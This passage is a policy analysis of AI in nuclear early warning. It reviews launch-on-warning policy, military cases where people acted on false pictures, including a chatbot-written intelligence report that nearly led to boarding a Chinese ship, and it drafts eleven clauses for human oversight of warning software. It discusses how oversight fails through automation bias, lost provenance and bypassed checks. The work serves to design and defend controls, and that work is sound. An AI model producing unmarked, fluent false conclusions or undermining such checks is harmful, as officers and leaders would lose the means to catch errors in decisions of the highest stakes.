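The Biden administration's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* states that the United States keeps the ability to launch during an attack but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". U.S. forces are meant to withstand a first strike. The same paragraph contains the pledge to keep a human in the loop and an assurance that the president would have "sufficient time" to gather information and consider what to do. That assurance is reasonable for a regional crisis but hard to reconcile with the time available in a massive attack.

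The Trump administration has not replaced this text with a new formal review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that the 2018 review was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). Relying on the 2018 review probably makes little difference to launch policy, because Chambers and colleagues, writing while that review was in force, also said that several administrations had a policy of not relying on launch on warning.

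*DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that a less formal strategy review was still under way in September. Colby reportedly wants to put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces and more on limited, regional nuclear options. If the Arms Control Association is right about the incentives, putting less emphasis on destroying their nuclear forces could give Russia and China less reason to launch early.

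Chambers and colleagues treat "launch under attack" as another name for launch on warning, while Hays uses it to mean launching only after the first nuclear explosions. Drafters who restrict one without defining it could leave the other unrestricted, so they should state whether a launch may happen before any warhead has landed.

Much less is public about Russia, though it said in 2006 that retaliation would require confirmation from several systems. Vaddi mentions Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built so it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. In principle, such a system gives leaders less reason to launch on warning, because retaliation no longer depends on their survival. It does so by relying more on machines at the point where the human-in-the-loop pledges require a human.

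China may be moving towards a faster response. In its November 2025 white paper, the government said it was improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". The Pentagon reported a month later that China was making progress towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch after detecting an attack. The Arms Control Association points out that the white paper doesn't confirm this. If the Pentagon is right, China is using better warning to respond sooner, as the sceptics would predict, though no public evidence shows that AI is responsible.

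Governments could also gain time to assess warnings, without any new technology, by telling each other about missile tests in advance. The United States has proposed launch notices among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, but the five haven't agreed to them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China reportedly gave Washington little notice before testing a submarine-launched missile in July 2026. On 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which could cover the proposal.

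## Recent military cases of people acting on a false picture

No government has disclosed a nuclear alarm in which AI played a part, so the closest field evidence comes from conventional operations. During the war with Iran in 2026, false intelligence led American forces to strike a school and nearly led them to board a Chinese ship. They were using AI in their intelligence and targeting work at the time. In two older cases, American crews shot down friendly aircraft without modern AI, which helps show how much of the problem is new. In all four cases, people were in a position to stop the action.

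### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and they prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials checked the report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

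Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of how the error happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

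The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because military decision-makers are used to treating reports in that format as reliable. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unchanged, readers would have known it came from a chatbot. Officials apparently learned that AI was involved only when they investigated, so the report probably didn't mention it. If the report cited both open sources and intercepts, two kinds of evidence would also have seemed to agree, even though a single chatbot had interpreted both.

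*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) calls the incident a likely "textbook example" of automation bias. The public facts don't quite establish that, because nobody has said what contrary evidence the analyst could have checked. The label fits the report's readers even less, because they thought they were trusting an analyst. Training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless they knew AI had produced the finding.

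Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while having "so much less visibility" into its sources.

The operation was stopped after someone examined the report more closely, but the public accounts don't explain who did so or why. It is therefore unclear whether a routine check of the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship worked, though very late, or whether the outcome depended on the luck of one officer being curious.

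The account rests on four unnamed sources. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to CNN's report as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The sequence of events is reasonably well supported for an anonymous account, but the claim that the intelligence report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific, where the intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell how bad the chatbot's mistake was. No one has published how many AI-assisted reports the military circulated that spring, so readers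 can't tell from this case how often such errors happen.

CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That uncertainty is plausible because the Pentagon set out in January 2026 to put leading models "directly in the hands" of its three million personnel. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that officials told CNN different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. An inspector who examined only the AI systems a command had formally bought for intelligence work could miss a chatbot that an analyst was using.

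### The school in Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force. In March, Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found that American officers targeted the school using outdated data.

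Comparing old and new satellite pictures would have shown that the building was no longer part of the base. Just Security describes a fence put up between 2013 and 2016, three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls decorated in blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the target data, still labelled the building as military. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly turned that data into coordinates without checking it against current images.

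At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in an intelligence tool not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

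Commanders did have a more general warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that the software used to develop targets contained alerts that the intelligence was old and needed rechecking, and that three sources told CNN officials ignored them for "expediency". In this case, people with the authority to wait could see that the data was old and went ahead anyway.

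The alerts may have been too common to be useful. The Decoder reports that in the mid-2010s some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. If a large share of the Iranian targets carried the same alert, commanders couldn't have used it to identify the school. A message that the building now had a playground and its own entrance would have been much harder to dismiss.

Two other checks might have caught the error. One is target vetting, an optional review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether Central Command used it for this strike. The other is the Pentagon's list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals. A former official told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date and that the Trump administration had cut the office updating it.

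### Whether AI was to blame

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said the base was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI might even have prevented the strike, because a simple internet search could have found the school.

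This explains convincingly how the false label arose, but it shows less convincingly that AI would prevent such errors, since the government already had a correct record and a working alert. A tool that found the school again would have helped only if its finding reached the commanders and they acted on it.

Other reports give AI a larger role. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that media reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day.

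These accounts are compatible, because Maven could have suggested or ranked a building that people had mislabelled years earlier. But no public evidence shows that it suggested the school, or that anyone approved the strike because it did. Central Command declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked whether AI had a role. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played, if any.

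If AI contributed, it most plausibly did so by increasing the number of targets. A thousand strikes in a day is one every minute and a half, though this isn't the time reviewers had for each target, since they can work in parallel and begin days ahead. If software multiplies the targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets less attention, and commanders who want the whole list ready have a reason to skip the alerts. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small". The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so this explanation remains an inference.

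Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The change could help if the review uses current images or public maps, as some targeting experts have proposed. If it only rereads the same database, it will find the same wrong label. Public accounts don't specify which sources the review uses or whether a commander can bypass it.

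The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. An outside general submitted a first version of the investigation in April, but Central Command kept it, and only a handful of officers could see what the people involved had told investigators. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July leaders had not ordered the usual full intelligence review either. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review. Either way, officers were still launching strikes without lessons that might have prevented another mistake. Larry Lewis, who has advised the government on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a human or a machine decides.

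### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been firing drones and missiles at the ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. The first missile destroyed that jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missed another jet by one or two plane lengths. The Navy's investigation, which TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes at length, is the most detailed official account of any of these cases.

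Several sources of information had failed or weakened that night:

- The ship's *identification friend or foe* (IFF) system, which sends aircraft a radio query that friendly ones answer with a code, was faulty.
- Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening.
- The ship had reduced its own radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the firing.
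- The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

The crew on duty did not know the IFF system wasn't working. They also believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, so two jets that appeared as "unknown" looked suspicious. According to Air Force Times, investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

Suppose a working IFF system gets an answer from 95% of friendly jets and never gets one from an enemy missile. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the system is broken, silence is equally likely from both, so it doesn't help tell them apart. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will therefore mistake the silence for strong evidence of an enemy.

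Contrary evidence arrived too late or in the wrong place. A pilot radioed "Stop shooting at us", and the strike group's lawyer noticed that a supposed missile's track was marked as friendly. The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The ship fired the two missiles within about a minute of each other, so even a prompt order might not have prevented the second launch.

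Investigators held the captain responsible, finding that the decision to shoot was wrong given "the totality of information available". That may be fair, since the captain could have learned about the broken systems beforehand. But they also concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other warships, so a second opinion from another ship might have been less independent than it seemed.

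### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the first shooting, the Tornado had not answered the battery's electronic friend-or-foe query, the battery lacked its normal links to headquarters, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

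In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three weaknesses in the system. IFF had worked poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Batteries also lacked a reliable view of what other units' sensors were detecting. Finally, the system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

The designers automated so much of the system because they built it for heavy missile attacks, in which people would have no time to assess each target. In Iraq, however, friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny error rate was likely to produce a few shootings. The same base-rate problem makes most nuclear alarms false. The board recommended giving operators more control, and noted that this would require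 changes to the software, displays and training. Telling the same crews to be more careful would not have corrected the wrong label on the screen or given them more than about a minute to question it.

### Four kinds of failure

The cases involve four kinds of failure. The data may be wrong, or people may draw a wrong inference from good data. They may also lose the record of the information's origin and handling (its provenance), or fail to check the information.

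| Case | Wrong data | Wrong inference | Lost provenance | Failure to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Not known | Yes, by a chatbot | Yes, the report apparently hid AI's role | Until just before the boarding |
| Minab school | Yes, an outdated label | No, the conclusion followed from the label | Partly: the alert survived, but the analyst's note did not reach planners | Yes, commanders bypassed the alerts |
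| USS Gettysburg | Yes, missing identification and position data | Yes, by the crew | Partly: the crew didn't know which systems had failed | Yes, despite other available information |
| Patriot batteries | Yes, no valid IFF reply from the Tornado | Yes, by the classification software | Not the main problem | Yes, with little time or outside information |

AI caused none of the known errors in the data, so removing it would not have prevented them. People let the label on the Minab school go out of date, and faulty equipment hid the identity of the Gettysburg's targets. AI can, however, spread such errors further and faster.

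The Patriot cases show that machines made wrong inferences long before chatbots. But a Patriot battery only sorted flying objects into a few types, and its designers knew in advance which confusions to test for. A chatbot can be wrong about almost anything, including a cargo manifest, and present the result in fluent prose. Nobody could have tested it on every question an analyst might ask.

The strongest argument against AI here is that it obscured where the conclusion came from. The analyst could have written a misleading report by hand, but would have had to find the sources, and a colleague could have asked about them. With a chatbot, even the analyst may not have known which source led to the conclusion. The second use of AI then removed the last sign that a machine had been involved.

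Failure to check is also an old problem, and AI probably makes it worse by increasing the amount to check. In the clearest report, from the war in Gaza, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, cited by Keating, reported that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI system called Lavender, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. If so, reviewers had little time for each case and knew about the errors. The bypassed alerts at Minab followed a similar pattern, but nobody has shown that trust in AI was the reason.

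Time explains much of the difference in outcomes. A cargo ship moves slowly, so officials could still cancel the boarding when aircraft were already in the air. The Gettysburg and Patriot crews had seconds or minutes, and could not call back a missile once they realised their mistake. Commanders at Minab had more time, since the label had been wrong for about a decade, but they chose not to use that time.

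### What carries over to nuclear warning

Nuclear warning has stronger protections than any of these operations had, including two kinds of sensor, several command posts and voice checks with the sensor sites. Its staff see false alarms constantly and expect to dismiss them, whereas the Gettysburg's crew expected an attack. A chatbot's false report could not by itself put a missile track on a radar screen. The American staff who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had direct sensor data that the crews in 2003 and 2024 lacked.

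Having many sensors is less reassuring than it seems, though, because they can all fail together. The Gettysburg had at least four ways to recognise a friendly jet, and all of them had failed or weakened on the same night. Combat made this more likely by wearing out equipment and keeping crews too busy to deal with faults. In a war, nuclear warning sensors would face jamming, damage and overload at the same time, just when a false alarm would be most believable.

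The same time pressure can weaken procedures. Central Command had alerts, an optional review and lawyers, but its commanders bypassed the alerts at the start of a major campaign because they were in a hurry. Nuclear procedures are stricter and staff practise them daily, but almost always in peacetime. The 2011 STRATCOM instruction already allows a site commander to relax one human check on missile reports in a crisis to save time.

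The Chinese ship case applies most directly to intelligence about an enemy's intentions, which staff combine with sensor data when they assess a warning. A chatbot's claim that a rival was dispersing its missiles could end up in a standard-format report in the same way. Staff can't use radar to check what a government intends to do. They could look for other signs, such as vehicles leaving a base, but they would first need a reason to doubt the report.

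An AI error could also affect nuclear warning without entering the warning system. If American troops had boarded the ship, the United States and China might have been in a real crisis. Any alarm is more believable during a crisis, so a chatbot's mistake about cargo could have made officers more likely to believe a false alarm from an ordinary sensor fault a few days later. A review of every AI tool in nuclear command, control and communications would not have covered that chatbot.

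## What an oversight requirement would have to specify

A drafter first has to decide how far upstream the duties begin, because a mistake made outside nuclear command, control and communications can still affect a nuclear warning. The eleven clauses below address failures seen in the false alarms, the experiments and the recent operations. They suit a state with two kinds of warning sensor and several command posts, such as the United States. The wording is illustrative and does not come from existing law, and the times and rates are starting points for negotiation.

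### Which systems count

> Clause 1. These duties apply to any software, whoever owns it, if an error in its output could change the warning assessment that reaches a leader. They cover software that filters, links, classifies, attributes, scores, ranks or summarises information, and software that reports whether a sensor is working.

A drafter could list functions by risk instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, sorts possible uses of AI into eight groups, from weapons research to directing the forces. Hays rates individual uses, putting automated threat assessment by opaque models at high risk, software that ranks information in command centres at medium, and routine monitoring of early-warning sensors at low.

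A list is quick to apply, but its labels can mislead. A program that checks sensors for faults sounds harmless, but its mistakes could lead staff to dismiss a real attack. The test in clause 1 covers that program because the test is based on what an error could do. It also covers ordinary software, which avoids an argument about the definition of AI.

The requirement would cover a very long list of systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 that belong to nuclear command, control and communications, according to Shanahan, and many other networks feed into them or could. The drafter can grade the duties to answer critics who would say that nobody could comply with so wide a rule. All the duties would apply to software whose output goes straight to warning staff, but only the marking duty in clause 4 would apply to an analyst's chatbot in a conventional command.

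### A separate channel and the original data

> Clause 2. At least one warning channel must share no trained model, training data, processing software or communications link with any other. Command posts must receive that channel's report separately from the combined picture.

This clause guards against common-mode failure, which can make two sensors agree on the same false alarm.

In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) suggests the cheaper measure of using several AI models trained on different data, which would limit the harm from one corrupted data set. This would be a useful addition to a separate channel but a poor replacement for one, because models trained on different years of records from the same satellites could all learn the same mistake about sunlit cloud, and a fault in the computer that runs them would affect them all.

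Full separation rules out some useful cooperation. For instance, a satellite report can be used to aim a radar, but the clause, read strictly, would forbid this. The drafter could allow it on the condition that the radar still applies its usual threshold before reporting an object.

Staff need a channel cut off from the other sensors for the occasions when the combined picture is wrong. Engineers will object that this channel is less accurate than the combined picture. They are probably right, but staff would still have the combined picture as well. The state would have to pay for a second set of computers and links that look redundant almost every day.

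> Clause 3. Every command post that assesses a warning must be able to open each sensor's own detections within 10 seconds, including those software has rejected. Software may mark a doubtful track but may not delete it. Before confirming an alarm, an officer must record one thing in the sensor data that supports the alarm.

The clause requires the sensor's own detections, before any other source has influenced them, which is roughly what the command posts had in 1979 and 1980. A demand for "raw data" is too vague, because most watch officers could not interpret unprocessed infrared readings.

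The volume of detections looks manageable for now, since the Space Force's figure of about 6,500 potential missile events a month comes to about nine an hour. More sensitive satellites will raise that number, so the clause lets officers open the detections on request rather than putting them all on the main screen.

People often don't look at the evidence in front of them, as the radiologists' eye movements showed. The last sentence of the clause is there for that reason, and complying with it takes a few seconds per alarm. Officers may learn to type the same phrase every time, though a reviewer could spot that in the logs.

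### Labels on reports and scores

> Clause 4. If a language model drew conclusions for a report, summarised its sources or formatted its text, the author must state the most substantial of these uses in the first line. The author must also state how many original sources the report rests on. Any later report that relies on it must repeat both statements.

Shanahan proposes a narrower rule, which would require explicit disclosure of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. The report on the Chinese ship was about cargo, so his rule would probably not have covered it. But he also warns that AI output written for other purposes can enter nuclear planning without attribution, which is a good reason for the wider rule.

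The requirement uses grades because AI use is spreading. If every report carried the same mark, staff would soon ignore it, as commanders ignored the old-data alerts before the Minab strike. The source count keeps staff from treating three reports of one rumour as three pieces of evidence. Intelligence agencies will object that their sources are secret, but a count reveals much less than a list, and the agency could reserve the list for a cleared reviewer.

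An analyst who used an unapproved chatbot could leave the mark off. The state can make this less tempting by building automatic marking into approved tools and by penalising analysts for concealing AI use but never for using it.

> Clause 5. Software must display each confidence score beside either the false-alarm and missed-event rates that testers measured at the same setting or the word "untested". The display must show whether the score already includes intelligence or the political situation. Software must not display a probability that the country is under attack.

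The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing models on data relevant to their actual use, which may be highly secret, because public tests aren't enough. Tests on that data could supply the error rates for missile detection, but not for a judgment that the country is under attack. The last sentence of the clause therefore bans giving an error rate for that judgment.

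A softer version would let the screen show a probability of attack if it also showed how likely an attack was before the alarm. Its supporters can argue that the president will want a single number and that someone will invent one if the screen doesn't show it. That may well happen, but the president can ask that person for reasons.

### Alert levels, authority and time

> Clause 6. No command may raise the alert level of nuclear forces on a machine's output alone. A named officer must first compare the output with data from a sensor that did not contribute to it.

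The Air Force adopted a similar rule for most conditions after the false alarms of June 1980. Kimball proposes "firebreaks" in command systems, including a physical gap between early-warning AI and launch authority. Clause 6 puts a firebreak much earlier, before the first military move a rival could see.

The objection is serious because an attack could destroy the bombers while the officer compares screens. By the earlier calculation, a single alarm in a crisis would be enough to justify starting the bombers' engines, but it leaves out how a rival might react to seeing them prepare. A drafter could reduce the risk from delay by exempting steps that a rival can't observe, such as waking the crews, and by limiting the comparison to a minute.

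> Clause 7. On every watch, one named officer at each step may reject a machine's output or report "not yet known". No one may punish, demote or mark down an officer for a rejection, delay or approval made in good faith. An outside board must approve any disciplinary charge that arises from an alarm.

Amoroso and colleagues explain why operators need protection as well as the authority to override the system. An operator who overrides it expects personal blame if the override goes wrong, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Amoroso and colleagues also cite a report that Israeli target reviewers felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. The requirement should therefore also ban appraisals based on speed or approval rates.

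The outside board answers a subtler problem. Investigators reprimanded Petrov over his log, so a ban on punishing dissent would not have protected him.

The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, recommends in *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024) that states hold individuals responsible for errors attributed to overreliance on technology. This conflicts with protecting officers from punishment for their judgments. If officers faced punishment only for trusting the machine too much, their safest course would be to reject every warning, including one of a real attack. A state could hold officers responsible and still protect their judgments if commanders may discipline an officer for skipping a required check but never for the conclusion that followed it. Commanders could still reassign an officer who did badly in repeated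 exercises, so the protection would not shield incompetence.

> Clause 8. Before a medium- or high-confidence assessment goes to the president, an officer who has seen the separate channel must have 60 seconds to argue that the warning is false. The briefing must include that argument and the time when the next sensor should confirm or contradict the warning.

A minute is a third of the time Blair's timeline gives the warning teams for their first assessment. The drafter could instead require everyone to wait until the next sensor is due to report, which would produce better evidence but might take ten minutes. Another option is to reserve any time AI saves for dissent, which fits Higgins's view that AI should create time for decisions and not rush them. A panelist at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable went further and argued that slowness itself can calm a crisis, because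 diplomacy runs at human speed.

An appointed dissenter's objections can easily become a formality. The clause is meant to prevent this by requiring a dissenter who has seen different evidence, because adding a second student at the same screen did not help in Skitka's experiment.

Leaders may resist the clause for another reason. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) compares safeguards for forces run by AI. He expects commanders to welcome those that protect their control from hackers or faulty systems, and to resist those that let others question their orders. A dissenter questions the evidence, not the order, but a president might still find clause 2 much easier to accept than clause 8.

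> Clause 9. Officers must practise every month in a simulator in which the software is sometimes wrong, and must learn the right answer after each alert. Every watch must have enough staff to read the separate channel.

Amoroso and colleagues want training to build "reflective skepticism" as well as familiarity with procedure, partly because marketing shapes what people believe about AI before they use it. Under the Federation of American Scientists' risk framework, tests should also include operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

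Trainers have to choose how often the simulated software fails. If it is wrong in half the alerts, officers may learn to reject every alert, and if it almost never fails, they get little practice at catching its errors. Trainers should therefore score the true alarms that officers reject as well as the false ones they accept.

The staffing would cost little compared with the nearly $1 trillion the United States expects to spend on its nuclear forces over the next decade. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, so adding a post at each of the four main American command centres would take about twenty.

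Training alone can't prevent automation bias, so the oversight requirement would also give officers feedback and the sensor data to check.

### Updates, and working without AI

> Clause 10. No one may change a model, its settings or the sensors that feed it without testing the change on recorded missile tracks and telling every watch officer. The new version must run alongside the old one for 90 days, and staff must be able to restore the old one within five minutes. Connecting existing software to the warning chain counts as a change.

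This clause prevents unnoticed updates. Its last sentence addresses "function creep", in which a tool approved for a modest job is gradually put to a more sensitive use. The Federation of American Scientists' roundtable report lists preventing function creep among its policy options. The clause would require a new review before anyone connected a missile-defence product to nuclear warning.

Ninety days of parallel running would provide only weak evidence of how often the new version misses missiles. At five real missile events a month, it would face about fifteen. Even if it missed none of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. The test on recorded tracks therefore has to provide most of the evidence, and the parallel running mainly shows whether the software works with current sensors.

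Three months is also a long wait if a rival fields a new missile or an engineer finds a security flaw. The drafter could allow emergency updates, provided the separate channel stayed unchanged and the screen marked the new version "unproven".

> Clause 11. Every command post must be able to detect, assess and report an attack with all machine-learning software off. Crews must work this way for at least one full shift a month.

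Higgins and the European Leadership Network's framework both call for a fallback of this kind. Su and colleagues suggest a shutdown mechanism, modelled on a promise that large technology companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A shutdown mechanism is useful only if staff can still do their jobs without the AI, and people lose skills they never use. Command posts could take turns running practice shifts without AI, while the others keep theirs on.

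Maintaining old software for decades is expensive. The state could recover some of the cost by also using the software for the separate channel. But with the AI off, staff would have only that channel, and they would need to report lower confidence.

### How published proposals compare

Nearly all the published proposals are based on the view that a human in the loop is not enough, and most recommend testing. They differ mainly in whom they would bind and how precise they are.

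| Proposal | Who would act | What it adds | Closest clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists, risk framework | Pentagon offices, STRATCOM and the agency that maintains the warheads | Tests for invented content, overreliance and security | 5, 9, 10 |
| Amoroso and colleagues | States, through treaties or military manuals | Human-centred design, clear responsibilities, sceptical training | 3, 5, 7, 9 |
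| Su and colleagues | States and their regulators | Stricter standards for riskier uses, fail-safe reviews, shutdown | 1, 10, 11 |
| European Leadership Network, 2024 framework | States, assessing themselves | Parallel backups, manual fallback, provenance, skills tests | 2, 4, 9, 11 |
| Higgins | The United States | Independent sources, several models, warning that works without AI | 2, 3, 11 |

The 2024 framework comes closest to a list of clauses, but it pairs each measure with open questions, such as how robust the backup systems are, that a government could answer without changing anything. The Federation of American Scientists' risk framework names the offices that would write and apply the tests but does not say what counts as passing. Amoroso and colleagues address the watch officer's situation most closely, and would slow the software down at high-stakes decisions. But they do not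 require a separate channel, so a sceptical officer with a clear screen could still see two sensors repeat the same fault.

*Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a European Leadership Network commentary by Nikita Gryazin, is the most concise attempt to define human control in practical terms. He writes that decision-makers must know when AI generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Clauses 4, 5, 7 and 8 are close to these requirements. On their own, they would be of little use to a president, because challenging a confidence level requires evidence that only lower-level staff can collect.

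Saltini and Pan reject prescribing safeguards, arguing that fixed rules create "a false sense of security" and go out of date as AI changes. They would copy civil nuclear regulators, who set a measurable safety goal and let the operator decide how to meet it. They suggest, for example, keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year. Analysts would draw an *event tree*, a diagram of each sequence of failures that could lead to a launch, and multiply the probabilities along each branch.

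Suppose an AI system produces one serious false warning a year, and three safeguards each fail to stop it one time in 250. If they fail independently, the chance that a false warning gets past all three is about 1 in 16 million a year, which is within the limit of 1 in 10 million. Now suppose a shared fault defeats all three safeguards in one case out of 1,000. The risk rises to about 1 in 1,000 a year, about 10,000 times the limit. The result depends almost entirely on whether the safeguards fail independently, which could take testers centuries to prove from real alarms.

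Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and they would keep layers of redundant safeguards. They also accept that states may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence. A numerical goal is therefore most useful alongside the clauses, for finding the weakest safeguard. It can't yet replace them, because no state could show that it had met the goal.

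### Keeping AI out of some functions

Several proposals would ban AI from certain jobs however well it performed. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary of a US Senate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, calls on militaries to set out which decisions must stay under human control whatever the merits of AI. The bill would bar AI from launching nuclear weapons. The Senate's draft defence bill of June 2026 would do the same, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Neither launch ban covers AI's role in shaping the warning data.

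A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require senior Pentagon officials to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, including in nuclear command and control, and to notify Congress. It might cover a missile-track filter, depending on the bill's definitions. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* quotes critics who doubt that requiring approval from AI enthusiasts in the Pentagon would do much to restrain the use of AI.

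Kimball would keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets, both in war plans and after a war has begun. Alice Saltini, in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, called for a moratorium on neural networks in critical nuclear command systems until the technology is fully explainable. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) proposes a narrower moratorium, covering high-risk models identified by a scoring system.

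Full explainability may never arrive, and until it does, Saltini's moratorium could exclude a well-tested filter or a tool that detects faulty sensors. A better test is whether anyone can count a system's errors. A state could then allow a missile detector under the other clauses, but not a model that judges whether a nuclear attack is under way. Such a model might one day outperform people, as supporters of AI may argue, but its developers would have no real attacks on which to demonstrate this.

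### One alert under the pledge and under the clauses

Suppose that during a crisis a warning officer sees a single line on the screen reporting five missiles from a rival's silos, with 94% confidence and two sources in agreement. The officer reads the line, thinks it looks serious and passes it on. The American pledge of May 2026, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing the president's decisions. Officials could say they had kept that pledge even if the warning system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

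| On the screen | The bare pledge demands | The clauses demand | The officer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two sources agree" | Nothing specific | A mark on AI-written intelligence and a source count | The second source is an AI summary of one intercepted message |
| "94%" | Nothing specific | Error rates, and what the score includes | "Untested" on this new satellite; intelligence already included |
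| Five missiles | That a person takes part | A look at the sensor's own detections | Five bright spots along the edge of high cloud |
| No other sensor shown | Nothing specific | A report from the separate channel | A second satellite, with older software, sees nothing |
| Alert level | Nothing specific | No change before the comparison | No reason to raise it |

The officer now has good grounds to report no confidence in the warning, and can add that radar should detect any real missiles between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. The pledge would have allowed the officer to do all this, but it would not have guaranteed that the second satellite's report, the source count or the rejected detections would be available.

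If the launch had been real, the second satellite would probably have detected it too. The officer would then have reported medium or high confidence, and a colleague would have spent a minute arguing against that report. If the checks did not fit into the warning teams' existing three minutes, they could take a minute or two from the president's seven to ten.

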